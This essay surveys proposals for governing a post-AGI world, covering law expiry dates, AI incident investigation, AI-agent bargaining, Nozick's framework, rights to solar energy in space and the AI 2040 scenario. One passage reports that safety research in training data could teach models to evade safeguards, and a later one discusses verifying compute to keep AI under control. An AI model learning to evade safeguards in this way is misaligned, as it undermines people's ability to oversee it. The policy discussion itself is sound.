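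An expiry date on a law guarantees another decision, but the result depends on who has power when the date arrives, and it is not always what supporters of the expiry date wanted. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because its opponents only had to prevent a renewal. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put expiry dates on 16 new surveillance powers, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

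So expiry dates seem better suited to the privileges of powerful groups than to the protections of weak ones. A company's licence to run a country's power stations should probably expire. But if the national dividend also expired every ten years, the owners of AI could end it by blocking a single vote to renew it, and everyone else might by then have little power to resist.

### Institutions that find their mistakes

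A law that comes up for renewal is more useful if someone has learned whether it worked. Caleb Watney, who runs public policy at the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that governing AI will require many corrections rather than one master plan. In one of his examples, AI safety researchers mostly thought a few years ago that models should learn from research on AI safety, so that they would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is the opposite, because the same research can teach a model how to evade safeguards. A law that had required the earlier practice would now do harm.

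Watney suggests an independent body to investigate AI accidents and near misses, like the US National Transportation Safety Board. That board investigates plane crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it has less reason to hide a regulator's mistakes. He also wants engineers to be able to move quickly between AI companies and government. In addition, he wants two or three organisations to attempt the same task in different ways so that others can compare the results. Some of this would be cheap. He estimates that a fully capable Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, would cost about $84 million a year.

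Watney takes his title from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 about surviving nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. Von Neumann rejected the grand solutions of the time, such as banning the technology or abolishing war. Over the next decades, governments set up inspections, signed treaties and opened a hotline between Washington and Moscow. But they took eighteen years after Hiroshima to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Watney also says that at least twice, everything depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. He accepts that AI may leave no time for a decade of trial and error, and wants institutions to learn the same lessons in a few years.

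That may be possible for accidents, which show up quickly, but it is harder for changes in ownership or culture, whose effects can take a generation to appear. Crash investigators also have the advantage that everybody wants fewer crashes. An office that found AI ownership becoming dangerously concentrated would be reporting a problem that some powerful people wanted to keep, so its independence would matter more than its speed.

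### Spreading AI and governing it

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine propose making such concentration less likely from the start by averting catastrophes, diffusing AI widely and democratising institutions. They put averting catastrophes first because they expect a major attack or accident to make governments centralise control of AI, and they doubt that governments would later give that control back. They cite the Soviet Union as an example of this danger, because its leaders justified a dictatorship as a temporary step towards a stateless society.

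Their answer is to make widely available AI less dangerous. Companies that make DNA to order could check each request for sequences that could be used to cause a pandemic. Cities could test sewage for new diseases, and AI could rewrite the old, insecure software that runs power stations and hospitals. If enough of these defences worked, governments would have less reason to restrict access to AI. But the defences need to be in place before cheap AI makes attacks easy, and nobody can guarantee that they will be.

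Diffusion also depends on price. A system that cost $20,000 a year would be a bargain for a company that used it to replace a clerk, but the clerk could not afford one to start her own business. Drago and Laine hope that free models that anyone can run will push prices down. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, which conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give some AI systems property rights.

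Proposals for strengthening democracy include limits on money in politics, faster courts and legislatures, and AI tools that track which companies lobbied for a bill. Faster courts may be especially important, because if a government with AI agents can carry out an illegal order in an afternoon, a judgement against the order two years later will not undo much. Most of these reforms would need votes from legislators who benefit from the present system.

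Drago and Laine argue that their measures to keep people economically useful are worth considering even though they are temporary. This seems right, because people who keep their bargaining power for another ten years can use it to win votes, shares or rights that last longer. But the measures would protect people poorly if they spent those years assuming that their jobs were safe.

### Bargaining by AI agents

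Krier proposes that personal AI agents bargain on everyone's behalf. This would work without a common plan, but it has to deal with people who hold out for more money. Suppose a developer needs three neighbours to agree to a new building. Krier would have each neighbour privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and software would use the answers to make one offer with the same payment for all. He thinks nobody would gain by exaggerating, since an exaggerated figure could block the deal without raising that person's own payment.

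That is not quite true if everyone must agree, because the common payment has to satisfy the most reluctant neighbour. If the three would accept 10, 20 and 30, and say so honestly, each receives 30. But if the developer can afford 50 each, the third neighbour could claim to need 45, and each would receive 45. If he misjudged the developer's limit and claimed 55, a worthwhile building would not go up. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem is general. When a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation secret, and either might value the thing more, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. AI agents would make it easier to talk, but people would still have a reason to bluff.

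Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they name. At a rate of 2%, someone who claimed his house was worth 10 million in order to block a building would owe 200,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also punish an old woman who honestly would not leave her home at any price.

Unequal wealth is a harder problem. Krier suggests public vouchers so that everyone can have a good agent, and equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions. But a good agent doesn't give a poor family more money to bargain with. If a trucking company has the right to use a street and gains 20 from the route, a family that can spend only 5 to keep the trucks out can't stop them. If the family starts with a right to clean air, it might refuse to sell that right for less than 100, and the trucks will stay away. Krier would begin with the rights in existing law and let democratic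 politics change them, so his proposal depends on democracy continuing to work.

He hopes that public records of every deal would embarrass a ruler who broke one, and that automated audits would expose corruption. These measures could restrain a government that fears losing the next election, but they would do little against one whose army consists of obedient machines.

*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* is a more sympathetic critique of Krier. It objects to his focus on personal agents, which are only one of many possible tools, and to the suggestion that people must wait for AGI before they can coordinate better. A reader of Krier's essay argued that some effort is useful because it shows how much people care. A hundred neighbours who spend an evening at a planning meeting probably care about the building, but ten thousand objections may mean very little if people's agents can make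 them in a fraction of a second.

### Many societies at once

People who cannot agree or bargain could live under different rules. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people differ too much for one society to be best for everyone. He imagined a framework in which anyone could found a community, persuade others to join and run it by almost any rules, including communist or strictly religious ones, as long as members could leave. Nobody would need to design the best society in advance, because people would try many and abandon the bad ones.

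The right to leave needs protection. A community might claim that a young woman who wants to leave owes it for her education, and children might never hear that other ways of life exist. Nozick left such problems partly to a central authority. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* concludes from this that, in a world with superintelligent AI, someone must be strong enough to stop any community from trapping its members, and nobody can leave that enforcer's rule. Families without money would also need help to leave, as in Samuel Hammond's private cities.

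The most serious objection is that conflict between these societies could be catastrophic. Countries now put up with one another partly because they gain from trade. If a society could use AI to produce everything it needed, it would have less reason to tolerate neighbours whose values it hated. AI might also make it easy to build weapons that could kill most of humanity.

The numbers in this example are invented. If 100 societies each had a one-in-1,000 chance every year of using such a weapon, the chance that none did so in fifty years would be less than 1%. If better defences and inspections cut each society's yearly chance to one in 100,000, that chance would rise to about 95%. A single inspectorate might achieve this, but if it had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a tyranny, the chance of that happening within the fifty years would be about 22%. The example suggests that diversity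 and central enforcement each carry a risk that quickly adds up, and that technology which makes defence easier than attack would reduce the need for a powerful enforcer.

### Permanent or expiring rights in space

The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. MacAskill warns that a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without using force. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it is unclear what companies may do there, and a 2015 American law lets citizens own the resources they extract. MacAskill fears that, in practice, those who seize resources in space will get to keep them.

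Suppose a company wants to put solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, and governments must decide whether to give it rights to the energy forever or for thirty years. A utopian would first work out who ought to have the energy in the end. If she decided on equal shares for everyone, she would make them permanent so that nobody could undo the right answer. But she would have to know whether "everyone" included people not yet born and digital minds, and nobody could correct a mistake later.

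A protopian would focus on the immediate problem. If the Earth were short of power and investors insisted on permanent rights, he might grant those rights. A careful follower of Popper would license one small group of collectors and see what happened.

Someone aiming for viatopia would prefer the thirty-year licence, with no renewal unless other countries agreed. Investors might not lose much. If they value each year's income at 10% less than the previous year's and the collectors earn a steady amount, the licence would be worth about 96% as much as permanent rights. But in an economy transformed by AI, the income might grow by 8% a year. The licence would then be worth only about 57% as much, and the company would have a strong reason to fight for permanent rights.

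The governments that grant the licence must also be able to end it. After thirty years the company might have more energy, machines and weapons than they do, so an expiry date would need a limit on how many collectors one owner may build. Expiry would not work for ships that leave the solar system, because nobody could call them back. MacAskill suggests requiring international agreement before such a ship leaves, and he would rather delay large-scale use of space. In this case the three approaches give different advice, though a protopian who counted irreversible decisions among today's urgent problems would end up close to MacAskill.

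### Looking for a plausible path

In July 2025 David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, helped run a workshop on life after AGI. Its speakers discussed competition between states, the future of democracy and how people might live beside far more capable beings. Afterwards he wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". To him, the best plan still seemed to be asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights held. He worried that the event might give the impression that experts were calmly handling the situation, a remark that the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* also reports.

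Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep a small share of the income forever. But he argued that they would be in a very vulnerable position, like a powerless head of state in an economy they did not understand.

The most detailed answer since then is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it in their summary of an interview with him. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research and to check each other's compliance. AI companies publish how they train their models, so other companies and countries catch up and nobody keeps a monopoly. AI stays at about the level of the best human experts for years, until superintelligence arrives in 2040. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs,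 and everyone receives a dividend.

Kokotajlo's team thinks verification is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. But the team gives anything like the plan only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even then, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

The plan partly answers Duvenaud because it describes how people might get from the present to a good future. *Mapping Positive Visions* found that most hopeful visions leave this out. Still, such an unlikely path is not quite what he was asking for, and the scenario focuses more on controlling AI than on how people without jobs would keep control of their governments.

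Kokotajlo's team also wants the slowdown to be reversible. If the agreement collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centres they had built since signing it, so that neither could race ahead faster than before. Destroying them would not bring back the jobs people had lost, or the skills and bargaining power that went with those jobs.
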